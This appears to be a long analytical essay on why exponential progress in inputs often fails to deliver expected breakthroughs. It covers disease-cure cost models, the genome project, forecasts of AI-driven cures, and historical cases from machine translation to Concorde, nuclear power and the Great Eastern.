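| After 30 years | 1,000 | 101 | 70 |
| After 50 years | 1,000 | 447 | 171 |
| After 100 years | 1,000 | 1,000 | 503 |
| Last cure | Year 30 | Year 61 | Year 171 |

After ten years, nobody could tell from the number of cures which of these worlds they were living in, even though the last cure is 20 years away in one and 161 years away in another.

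When each cure costs 1 percent more than the last, exponential growth in spending produces only steady progress. After the early decades, each ten-year doubling of the budget adds about 70 cures, or seven a year. Chess ratings and weather forecasts have also improved fairly steadily while computing power multiplied.

Suppose that, near the start, researchers find a single method that cures 300 diseases at once and costs almost nothing. If the other diseases each cost the same to cure, the last cure comes only five years earlier, in year 56 instead of year 61, because by then the budget is paying for 50 or more cures a year anyway. If the cost per cure rises instead, the effect depends on which diseases the method cures.

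| Diseases the method cures | Last cure, if each costs 1% more |
|---|---|
| None | Year 171 |
| The 300 cheapest | Year 171 (less than a week sooner) |
| 300 spread evenly along the list | Year 166 |
| The 300 most expensive | Year 128 |

The 300 cheapest cures account for less than a thousandth of the total cost, and the 300 most expensive for about 95 percent. Patients with the easier diseases would still benefit greatly, because they would get cures decades earlier. If the method arrived in year 20 and worked on 300 uncured diseases, the number of cures would jump from 36 to 336, a total researchers would otherwise not reach until year 76. The jump would look like proof of the argument, even if the date of the last cure had barely changed.

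A method that made every remaining cure cheaper would be more reliable. Halving all the costs at the start brings the last cure forward by about ten years, the time the budget takes to double. Cutting them to a tenth brings it forward by about 33 years when costs are rising.

The model counts every disease equally, although some affect far more people than others. It also treats money as the only limit, so it can't account for a disease that no amount of money would cure.

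### What penicillin did to syphilis

Penicillin is one of medicine's most effective cures, but AI Impacts found that American deaths from syphilis between 1916 and 2015 never departed from the earlier trend by more than ten years' progress. Reported cases fell steeply after 1941, also without a large jump. AI Impacts looked briefly at the effectiveness of treatment and its full cost, and neither seemed to have jumped, though it was less confident about those findings.

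Part of the explanation is that before penicillin, doctors had been treating syphilis since about 1910 with arsenic compounds, which worked to some extent. Also, deaths from syphilis usually come many years after infection, so even a drug that cured every new patient overnight would take decades to show its full effect on deaths.

Penicillin was still an important advance. It also worked on many other infections, which a chart of deaths from one disease leaves out. But the result is a reason not to assume that a cure will end a disease. American syphilis cases have climbed again since about 2000, even though penicillin still works. Amodei also distinguishes developing a cure from eradicating the disease.

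### The war on cancer and the price of a new drug

The United States committed itself to defeating cancer with the National Cancer Act of 1971. Fortune (2004) concluded that the country was still far from winning. The magazine expected about 563,700 Americans to die of cancer in 2004, and the yearly toll had risen 73 percent since 1971.

Those numbers make the campaign look worse than it was, because the population had also grown by about 40 percent and become older. Adjusted for age, the American death rate from cancer peaked in 1991 and had fallen by about a third by 2022, according to the American Cancer Society. Much of the improvement came from people giving up smoking. Earlier detection and better treatment also helped, but none of these advances resembled a general cure.

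The average also hides cancers for which survival has barely improved. In 2011, Javorsky, whose father had cancer of the oesophagus, found that about 20 percent of patients with that cancer survived for five years. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, Javorsky (2026) reports that the figure is now 21.9 percent.

New drugs have meanwhile become much more expensive to develop. In *The exponential cost of progress*, the computer scientist Daniel Lemire cites Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards), under which the cost of a new drug doubles about every nine years. His explanation is similar to the thousand-disease model. In his account, handwashing and simple vaccines were cheap and saved many lives, and researchers are left with diseases of old age that are far harder to treat. Lemire expected a new drug to cost $50 billion within 20 years, but at the law's rate costs would rise only 4.7-fold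 in that time, so a $3 billion drug would cost about $14 billion.

In the thousand-disease model, Eroom's law could prevent researchers from ever curing most diseases. If the cost of a cure doubled every nine years while the budget doubled every ten, they would cure fewer diseases each year than the year before, and would never cure more than about 130 of the 1,000. If the budget doubled every eight years instead, they would cure all 1,000 in about 245 years.

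New drugs are an imperfect measure of new cures, because many drugs only slow a disease and some cures treat several diseases. Drug development has also picked up since its worst years, with the main drug centre of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approving 21 new drugs in 2010 and 50 in 2024. Javorsky's claim that approvals "have remained flat for decades" is too gloomy, but approvals have still grown much more slowly than computing power, which has grown exponentially.

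Lemire was not pessimistic. He expected the world to have more money to spend and many more people to employ in research, since many capable young people can't find research careers. In the model, that means the budget grows faster, which is needed to keep up with rising costs.

### The Human Genome Project

Kurzweil presents the Human Genome Project as a victory for the doubling argument. The project began in 1990 to read the three billion letters of human DNA. By his account, it had finished 1 percent after seven years, and critics calculated that the whole job would take 700 years. Kurzweil replied that the amount read had been doubling every year, and that 1 percent is only seven doublings from 100 percent. In 2003 the project announced that it had finished, slightly ahead of his schedule.

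He was right about the date and the critics were badly wrong, but the work did not follow his curve. Doubling every year from 1 percent in late 1997 would have brought the project to 6 or 7 percent by June 2000, when its leaders announced a working draft. They were nearly ten years into what *NHGRI commemorates 20th anniversary of White House event announcing draft human genome* (Ganguly, 2020) describes as a 13-year project. According to an announcement from the time, which Frank Zollmann posted online, the draft covered an estimated 90 percent of genes, though with gaps and errors.

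Most of that draft came in one burst. The scientists who ran the project reported in 2001 that coverage of the genome had risen from about 10 percent to more than 90 percent in roughly 15 months, a doubling time of under five months. For much of the 1990s, they had been mapping chromosomes and testing their methods on smaller stretches of DNA. Then new sequencing machines arrived that needed far less attention from technicians, and a few large centres ran them around the clock. From 1998, the project also had a rival, Celera Genomics, which planned to break the whole genome into random pieces and use computers to put them back in order.

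Better machines and a race put the project well ahead of the yearly doubling curve, and it then spent three years closing gaps and correcting errors. So the doubling did not continue by itself for seven years. Kurzweil could fairly answer that exponential progress usually happens this way, with new technology arriving when the old one is too slow. The critics who drew a straight line had not allowed for any such improvement.

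The end of the project fits his argument less well. The "complete" genome of 2003 left out about 8 percent, mostly long repetitive stretches that the machines of the time couldn't piece together. At one doubling a year, going from 92 percent to 100 would take about six weeks. But the missing part was a different kind of problem from the rest, and it took until 2022 for another group of scientists to fill it in, using machines that read much longer pieces of DNA.

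### What the genome did for medicine

When President Clinton announced the draft, he said humankind was about to gain "immense, new power to heal" (White House, *Announcing the Completion of the First Survey of the Entire Human Genome*, 2000).

Ten years later, sequencing had improved faster than computing. The science magazine Discover reported that the first genome had cost $3 billion and taken 13 years, while a new machine could read one in eight days for about $10,000. The cost had fallen 300,000-fold, or 18 halvings. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the $3 billion also paid for developing the methods, and later users had the first genome to guide them. If sequencing had followed the 18-month version of Moore's law, its cost would have fallen only about 100-fold in a decade.

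Discover found almost no drugs or treatments based on genome research. In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, the science writer John Horgan quoted a New York Times report that geneticists were "almost back to square one" in the search for the roots of common diseases. Some experts even thought the genome project had slowed the drug industry for a while by giving it more information than it could use.

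Ten years was too short a test because a new drug often takes longer than that to develop. More benefits have arrived since. Doctors now sequence tumours to help choose a treatment, and sequence the DNA of sick children to identify rare disorders they could not otherwise diagnose. A gene discovered in 2003 in families with very high cholesterol led to a new class of heart drugs in 2015.

In late 2023, Britain and the United States approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease. Researchers found the treatment's target by comparing the genomes of people whose blood differed in a helpful way. Scientists had known since the 1950s that a change in a single protein causes the disease. Even for one of the simplest genetic diseases, it took more than 60 years to get from the cause to this treatment.

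The doubling argument therefore held for the price of sequencing, but cures did not become 300,000 times easier to find. Sequencing shows which letters of DNA a patient has. Doctors still need to know what the letters do and how to change the outcome safely, and cheaper sequencing speeds up only some of that work.

### The first-step fallacy

In the 1960s, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, saw a mistake in optimism about AI that he named the first-step fallacy. It consists of treating an early success as evidence that the remaining steps to the goal are of the same kind. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later compared it to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky. An altimeter would show the climber making steady progress up to the summit.

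Dreyfus also objected to the word "step", which implies that a path to the goal exists and that the early success lies on it. If no such path exists, the success may still be useful, but it makes no sense to call it 1 percent of the journey. He was writing about AI, which has since gone far beyond the programs he first criticised, but his logical point doesn't depend on that example.

Some first steps do lead to the goal, though. The Wright brothers' first flights covered a few hundred feet, and 16 years later an aeroplane crossed the Atlantic. A critic in 1997 could have accused the Human Genome Project of the first-step fallacy, but the project went on to sequence 92 percent of the genome. Calling something a first step doesn't show whether the remaining steps are similar, so a forecaster needs evidence about those steps.

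The genome project had good evidence of this kind. Most human DNA is chemically similar throughout the genome, so a method that could read one ordinary stretch could read most others. The project's scientists also knew which repetitive stretches were likely to cause trouble. Medical researchers have no similar evidence that a drug for one disease will help with another.

Researchers can get better evidence by choosing test cases at random. Suppose a new method works on only a tenth of all diseases. If researchers picked three diseases at random, the method would have a one in 1,000 chance of curing all three, so three successes would be strong evidence that it works more widely. If they picked the three that looked most promising, three successes would be much weaker evidence. Researchers have good reasons to start with promising cases, but then they can't treat the results as a fair sample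 of the remaining diseases.

### Whether AI could cure every disease

Since 2024, the heads of AI companies have made a new version of the argument. Amodei thinks powerful AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary* that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. His best evidence is AlphaFold, which predicted the structures of 200 million proteins in a year, though working out a single structure could take a researcher years.

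Amodei bases his argument on the major discoveries that he thinks drive biology. A small number of people make most of them, often more than one each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool. If many more talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often, ten years would bring as many as a century does now. He doubts that anyone could fit a century of progress into one year, because experiments take time and scientists have to learn from one before they design the next.

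Even if he is right about the speed, his forecast doesn't show that every disease would be cured. In the thousand-disease model, a century of ordinary progress cures every disease if each cure takes the same amount of work, but only about half of them if each cure takes 1 percent more work than the last. Fifty years of progress cures 447 diseases in the first case and 171 in the second.

Javorsky answers that medicine isn't short of intelligence. She cites a claim that medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and, by some estimates, only 73 days by 2020, without a matching increase in cures. Doubling every 73 days means growing 32-fold a year, which is implausible for doctors' understanding of disease, so the figure probably describes the volume of publications and data. Her stronger point is that to find out whether a treatment works, researchers have to wait as long as the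 disease takes to develop in human bodies.

AlphaFold also had unusual advantages, as Transformer explains. Biologists had already built a large, clean collection of protein structures for it to learn from, the answer was always a 3D shape, and they knew how to check it. Cancer researchers have no comparable collection of data, and a cure could be anything from a small molecule to a living cell. Javorsky agrees that AI works well where good data exist, as in reading mammograms and predicting whether a new drug will be toxic.

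Clinical trials are the hardest part to speed up. If doctors want to know how many patients stay free of cancer for five years, they have to wait five years. Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so it takes a huge study to detect the benefit. When a treatment works very well, approval can be much quicker, as with the COVID vaccines, which regulators cleared in nine months. But the scientist Ruxandra Teslo, whom Transformer cites, argues that even if a drug is more likely to work, proving that it works takes just as long.

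How much these waits matter depends on whether researchers can run the trials at the same time. If 1,000 candidate drugs go into ten-year trials together and all of them work, every disease has a cure in ten years. If each disease needs three attempts, each building on the results of the last, the cures take 30 years. Amodei expects a few tries to be enough and hopes that better laboratory models will reduce the number. His critics expect the human body to keep responding in ways that no model predicts.

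The dispute sharpened in November 2026. In a video for investors, Amodei predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in less than a decade", according to Kalinic in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*. Dave Ricks, head of the drugmaker Eli Lilly, called this unlikely because much of biology is still unknown and proof requires randomised trials in people. Three months earlier, Amodei had conceded that the promise to cure cancer had become a cliché and that AI companies had yet to deliver on it.

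Mint's *Silicon Valley promises AI will cure disease. Drugmaker CEOs aren’t buying It* reports that Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, called a technology leader's claim that AI would cure 90 percent of human disease within seven years "complete BS." Vertex had tried about 50 AI companies on some 10,000 compounds, and none had produced a working drug on its own. That is useful evidence about the tools Vertex tested, but weaker evidence about the far more capable systems Amodei has in mind. Both sides also have money at stake, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and the drugmakers have businesses to defend.

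Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of success. In Fortune (2025), the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that new supercomputers could help turn most cancers into "manageable conditions" within five to eight years. A patient who lives for decades with a controlled cancer has nearly all the benefit of a cure, but still has the disease. Trey Ideker, who leads a federally funded cancer programme, expected AI and big data to make a "massive dent" in cancer over eight years, but not to solve it on their own.

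Readers can check some of these dates in advance by looking at the slowest stage. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Isomorphic Labs, the drug company Hassabis founded within Google's parent group, had cancer drugs in preclinical testing and hoped to begin human trials by the end of 2026. Kalinic repeats one social media user's calculation that the 20 most recently approved drugs had taken an average of 14 years from first human test to approval. At that pace, Isomorphic's drugs would reach patients around 2040. To meet the ten-year forecasts, they and many others would have to get through trials much faster.

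As of November 2026, no AI-designed drug had entered routine medical use, according to NDTV's *Cancer Will Be History In 10 Years*. If the first one treated a disease with a single known cause, it would be weak evidence that AI could produce a treatment for Alzheimer's. Several successes against diseases with complex causes would be much better evidence for Amodei's and Hassabis's forecasts, especially if researchers had not chosen those diseases for being easy.

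## Cases where steady improvement did not bring the expected leap

Nobody can judge the forecasts of AI-made cures yet, but the target dates of many older technology forecasts have passed. In five well-known cases, something improved for years, but the leap people expected from it came decades late or not at all.

### Machine translation

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed in a sentence, and the machine printed "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that computers might be translating in important fields within "five, perhaps three, years".

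*The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes a translation program with a vocabulary of 250 items and six rules. Each dictionary entry had at most two English equivalents, and numerical codes determined which one the program picked and whether it swapped the word with its neighbour. The stem *ugl-*, for example, could mean "coal" or "angle", and the program chose by checking the ending. Many of the codes worked only for the 60 or so sentences in the demonstration. Those sentences included no negatives, questions or joined clauses. Newspapers nevertheless reported that Dostert had claimed 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words.

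Computing power did not look like the obstacle. The developers called their IBM 701, which could do 2,000 multiplications a second, "overdesigned" for translation because it had so many features meant for physics and astronomy.

Computers became many times faster over the next decade, and American agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work before asking a committee to review the results. In ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), the committee concluded that nobody had produced a useful translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that nobody would soon. In one test, people reading unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21 percent slower than those reading human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. When the Georgetown team edited its machine translations in 1962, the work took slightly longer and cost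 more than ordinary translation. There was also little demand for a replacement for human translators, since about 500 were registered for work with the employment service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator.

The committee printed recent machine output beside sentences from 1954 and noted that the older ones were more readable. Hutchins calls this comparison invalid because the 1954 program handled only sentences selected for it, while the later programs worked on real articles. The comparison does explain why the 1954 demonstration had misled people.

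Victor Yngve, a researcher at MIT, did not think better hardware would be enough for automatic translation. He told the committee that translation required basic knowledge nobody had, and that it was "anybody's guess" when anyone would get it. But he was convinced that if automatic translation proved possible, progress in computers would make it economical.

American funding shrank, and Nelson (1967) reported that only a few institutions still had projects. A different method eventually succeeded. In the late 1980s, IBM researchers stopped writing rules and let a program learn from existing translations, such as the English and French records of the Canadian parliament. Neural networks became the main method in the 2010s.

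By 2024, the best programs were beating the human translations in a leading annual contest. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined the language pairs in which expert annotators had marked errors in both the human and the program translations. The human translation came first in five of six pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. The human translations had errors in 19 to 42 percent of the 2024 segments, so the programs had not necessarily beaten the best that a person can do. The contest's organisers have since called for an end to testing on easy texts (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

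The missing method also meant that nobody could estimate how much computing the task would take. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and estimated that training their larger translation model took 2.3 × 10^19 operations. The IBM 701 would have needed hundreds of millions of years to do that many. The researchers' machine, with eight graphics chips, took three and a half days, so it was about 38 billion times as fast as the 701, a gain of 35 doublings. A forecaster in 1954 who knew the requirement and assumed one doubling every two years would have expected such a machine in 2024, only seven years too late.

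### Speech recognition

The writer Robert Fortner declared in *Rest in Peas* (2010) that speech recognition had died without anyone noticing. The programs of the time guessed which words were most likely to follow each other, and for years they had improved as computers became faster and collections of text grew. But according to Fortner, their accuracy stopped improving in 2001 at 80 percent, while people reached as much as 98 percent. He wrote that adding data or computing power "made no difference", and that the failure undermined the wider expectation of intelligent machines.

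Part of Fortner's evidence was weak. A reader commenting on the economics blog EconLog (2010) pointed out that the curve in his chart ended in 2002. That was a year after its best result, too soon to show a long plateau. Another curve from the same source, for conversational speech, ran to 2004 and was still improving. However, Fortner also cited researchers at Carnegie Mellon University who had checked again in 2006 and found no change, and leading figures in the field had admitted that they could not collect data for every type of speech.

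The industry's defence was not much stronger. Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* compared his claim to declaring aeronautical engineering dead because airliners can't fly faster than 1,000 miles per hour. The comparison makes a fair point about usefulness but gives no reason to expect better accuracy.

Speech recognition still became more accurate. In 2011 Microsoft researchers used a deep neural network to match sounds to units of speech, and the error rate on a test of telephone conversations fell from 27.4 to 18.5 percent. Five years later the company reported an error rate of 5.9 percent on another set of telephone calls, about the same as that of professional transcribers. Human accuracy on those calls was therefore about 94 percent, lower than the figure Fortner had used.

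Fortner may have been right that more computing did little for the old method, but he was wrong to treat that as a limit on the task. Neural networks needed a great deal of data and computing, and both had become cheap while accuracy seemed to have stalled. Go programs had gone through the same kind of change in method in 2006. Dostert had earlier made a similar mistake to Fortner's when he inferred too much from one method's early success.

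### Supersonic airliners

The Douglas DC-3, which entered service in 1936, cruised at about 200 miles per hour. The Boeing 707 cruised at about 600 in 1958. Airliner speed had tripled in 22 years, doubling every 14 years. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected airliners to reach 1,350 miles per hour in early 1975. Concorde, which flew at that speed, began carrying passengers in January 1976.

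The forecast of speed was almost perfect, but expectations of what would follow were badly wrong. In the 1960s the US Federal Aviation Administration expected a market for 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. Boeing was so sure they would take the 747's passengers that it designed the 747 to work as a freighter too. Airlines flew only 14 Concordes, the last of which retired in 2003, and the Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year. Most airliners today cruise at about the speed of the 707, or slightly slower.

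The extra speed was expensive because drag rises steeply as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, and even a slender wing designed for supersonic flight is less efficient than a subsonic airliner's. At cruising speed, Concorde's wings produced about seven times as much lift as drag, while a 747's produced about 17 times as much. Concorde burned roughly three times as much fuel per passenger and had only about 100 seats to cover its other costs. Its sonic boom also disturbed people on the ground, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land, which left mainly ocean routes.

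Each increase in speed was also worth less to passengers than the one before. The table shows how long a 3,500-mile journey takes at cruising speed, ignoring stops.

| Aircraft | Miles per hour | Hours in the air | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-3 | 200 | 17.5 | |
| Boeing 707 | 600 | 5.8 | 11.7 |
| Concorde | 1,350 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Imaginary successor, twice as fast | 2,700 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Passengers still had to get to the airport and wait there, so the time saved was an even smaller share of the whole trip. Most of them did not think saving three hours was worth the fare.

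The economist John Quiggin had the same reluctance. In *Singularity review repost* (John Q, 2012), he describes waiting six weeks for a copy of Kurzweil's book to arrive from its American publisher, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a delivery by steamship. Air freight would have been much quicker, but it cost as much as the book.

The last premise, that reaching the required level delivers the goal, failed. Engineers reached the speed but did not achieve the goal of supersonic travel that ordinary passengers would buy. That might still happen. In 2025 a small American company, Boom, flew a test aircraft faster than sound, and President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban on supersonic flights over land.

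### Nuclear power

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". Historians disagree about whether he meant the reactors that utilities were about to build or nuclear fusion. In the 1960s the industry argued more soberly that larger reactors would cost less per unit of power and that builders would learn from each one, as Wright's law suggests.

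The first full-scale American nuclear power station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957 with a capacity of 60 megawatts. By the mid-1970s new reactors had capacities of more than 1,000 megawatts, an increase of four doublings in less than 20 years. In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission expected the United States to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but the country had 104 that year.

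American nuclear reactors became more expensive to build. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that the inflation-adjusted cost per unit of capacity rose two- to three-fold between reactors begun in the late 1960s and those begun a few years later. Many reactors still unfinished at the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 cost far more again. The US Energy Information Administration compared the final costs of 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 with the utilities' estimates, and found that the final costs were about three times as high on average.

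People still disagree about why costs rose. Supporters of nuclear power often blame safety rules that changed during construction, forcing builders to redo finished work. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, traced more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as supervising workers. They found that safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings.

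Experience in other countries suggests that the rise was not inevitable. Lovering and colleagues found much milder increases in several countries, and costs fell in South Korea, which built the same few designs repeatedly. American utilities ordered many different designs from different suppliers, so builders had less chance to learn from repetition. Critics of Lovering and colleagues reply that national cost figures are hard to verify, particularly where the state owns the builder.

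The doubling argument failed here at its first premise. Size and output were growing quickly, but the relevant measure was cost, which was not falling steadily.

### The Great Eastern

The British engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel had a good physical argument for building a giant ship. If every dimension of a ship grows by a factor of k, the space inside grows by k³ but the water's resistance grows only by about k², so the coal needed per tonne falls by a factor of k. A large enough ship could carry all the coal it needed to reach Australia and return, without buying any at expensive stations on the way.

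The Great Eastern, launched in 1858, was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. Brunel's rule implies that it should have needed about 2.9 times as much coal as a ship a fifth of its weight, or 42 percent less per tonne. But if it sailed less than about 58 percent full, it would use more coal per tonne of cargo than a full ship of the older size.

The ship apparently never filled its holds, according to Grace, and demand for passages to the Far East was never high enough to put it on the route it was designed for. Its owners tried the Atlantic instead. It had room for about 4,000 passengers, but only 35 people bought tickets for its first crossing, in 1860. It also hit a rock and tore a nine-foot gash in its hull, which was hard to repair because the ship was too big for the usual methods. After years of losses, its owners sold it for a small fraction of what it had cost.

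The new owners used the ship to lay the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1866, a use Brunel had not planned for. Otherwise its size no longer mattered, because a much smaller ship could have carried all their traffic. Shipbuilders took about 40 years to build a larger one, and by then far more people and goods were crossing the oceans.

### Which warnings were available

The Great Eastern's shortage of passengers was the easiest problem to foresee. Before construction began, investors could have counted the people and goods already travelling to Australia and the Far East and asked how many would have to switch to one ship. Cheaper passages might have created new traffic, but only a very large increase would have filled the ship.

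The problems with supersonic flight were also apparent more than a decade before Concorde entered service. In 1964 the US government flew supersonic aircraft over Oklahoma City for six months to find out how residents would react to the booms, and about a quarter said they could not learn to live with them. Engineers could estimate fuel consumption from wind-tunnel tests, but not predict that oil prices would roughly quadruple in 1973 and 1974, which made a weak business case hopeless.

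In nuclear power, the best warning was the lack of evidence about large reactors. In 1966 utilities were ordering reactors of around 1,000 megawatts, when the largest commercial ones running in the country had no more than about a quarter of that capacity. The utilities were attracted by low prices from manufacturers, who promised a complete plant for a fixed sum. The manufacturers based those prices on the costs they hoped to achieve, and they lost heavily. A utility could have learned this by waiting for the real costs of a few large plants, but those were not available until the 1970s.

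The obvious test of a machine translation program was to give it sentences that its designers had not seen. Other research groups were dismissive as soon as they read the newspaper reports, and Hutchins records that the Georgetown team abandoned the 1954 coding method a few months into its full-scale project in 1956. By 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had explained that researchers had solved many problems but "just the simplest ones" (quoted in Dreyfus, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, 1965). Anyone following the field could therefore have known that a method was missing.

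Forecasters could not have known when the leap in speech recognition would arrive. In 2009, a year before Fortner's post, researchers at the University of Toronto had used deep neural networks to recognise the separate sounds of speech in a small standard test. Fortner could have read about this work, but many earlier ideas had also done well on small tests and then failed on ordinary conversation. Chip engineers had faced the same uncertainty over clock speeds before 2004.

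A forecaster can often settle doubts about cost or demand in advance with a survey, a trial or a calculation. But when the method itself is missing, the forecaster should give a much wider range of dates, extending both earlier and later.

### What a list of failures can't show

These five cases can't show how often the doubling argument fails, because they were chosen for having failed. Someone looking for five failures could end up with the same list whether 5 or 95 of every 100 such forecasts were wrong.

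Which cases belong on such a list also depends on when it is written. In 1965 Dreyfus called machine translation the field's "most unequivocal failure". He also mocked the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer beat the champion after 40. A list written in 1990 could have included the war on cancer, a year before the age-adjusted death rate began to fall. In 2010 speech recognition would have seemed a safe choice. Well-informed people had taken the lack of success so far to mean that success would never come, and they were wrong.

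The original forecasts were still wrong. Dostert's goal was achievable, but it took about 60 years instead of five, and an investor who had relied on his date would have lost everything.

### Scored forecasts

To find out how often forecasts fail, researchers need to collect them before knowing the outcomes, or at least without choosing them by outcome. Albright's check of 100 forecasts from 1967 met this condition. Forecasts about computing and communication did best, and later studies suggest the same.

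Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, scored forecasts from a wide range of published sources. Quantitative forecasts, such as those that extended a trend, were more accurate than those based on judgement, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, though the reason was unclear from the data. Experts made the most predictions that eventually came true, but quantitative methods predicted the date better. Forecasts that missed were as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, whereas the forecasts in four of the five cases here were clearly too optimistic.

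Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, assessed several writers' predictions from the 1990s about warfare in 2020 and rated their overall accuracy as quite high. Forecasts about collecting and processing information were significantly more accurate than those about physical effects, such as speed or destructive power. This fits the pattern of the supersonic airliner, but the sample was small and covered one field.

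Kurzweil's predictions have been scored more closely than any other individual's. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. He scored the 2009 list himself in 2010. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, later recruited volunteers to score both lists. They rated each prediction on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. The table combines the two true ratings and the two false ratings, and the volunteers' results are approximate.

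| Scorer | Predictions for | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers, 2013 | 2009 | Just over 40% | About 45% |
| 34 volunteers, 2020 | 2019 | About a quarter | About two-thirds |

The first two rows concern predictions from the same book for the same year, so most of the gap between them comes from the scoring. Kurzweil counted 147 predictions and called 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", which allowed them to come true a little late, and the other 20 partly correct or wrong. He also knew what he had meant, so he could read vague statements generously. The volunteers had no stake in the result, but they were not experts in every subject and often disagreed. Neither percentage measures only foresight, because an author can pad a list with safe predictions.

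The fall between 2009 and 2019 is easier to interpret, because Armstrong used similar methods both times. The share of correct predictions fell by nearly half when the horizon went from ten years to 20. Some of the failed predictions may only come true late, but Kurzweil gave dates, and the volunteers were right to judge him by them.

Two of Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 show that hardware can improve as forecast without being used as forecast. He expected a $1,000 computer to do about a trillion calculations a second, and a graphics card released in 2008 for about $200 could do that. He also expected people to create most of their text by speaking to a computer, but in 2009 nearly everyone still typed.
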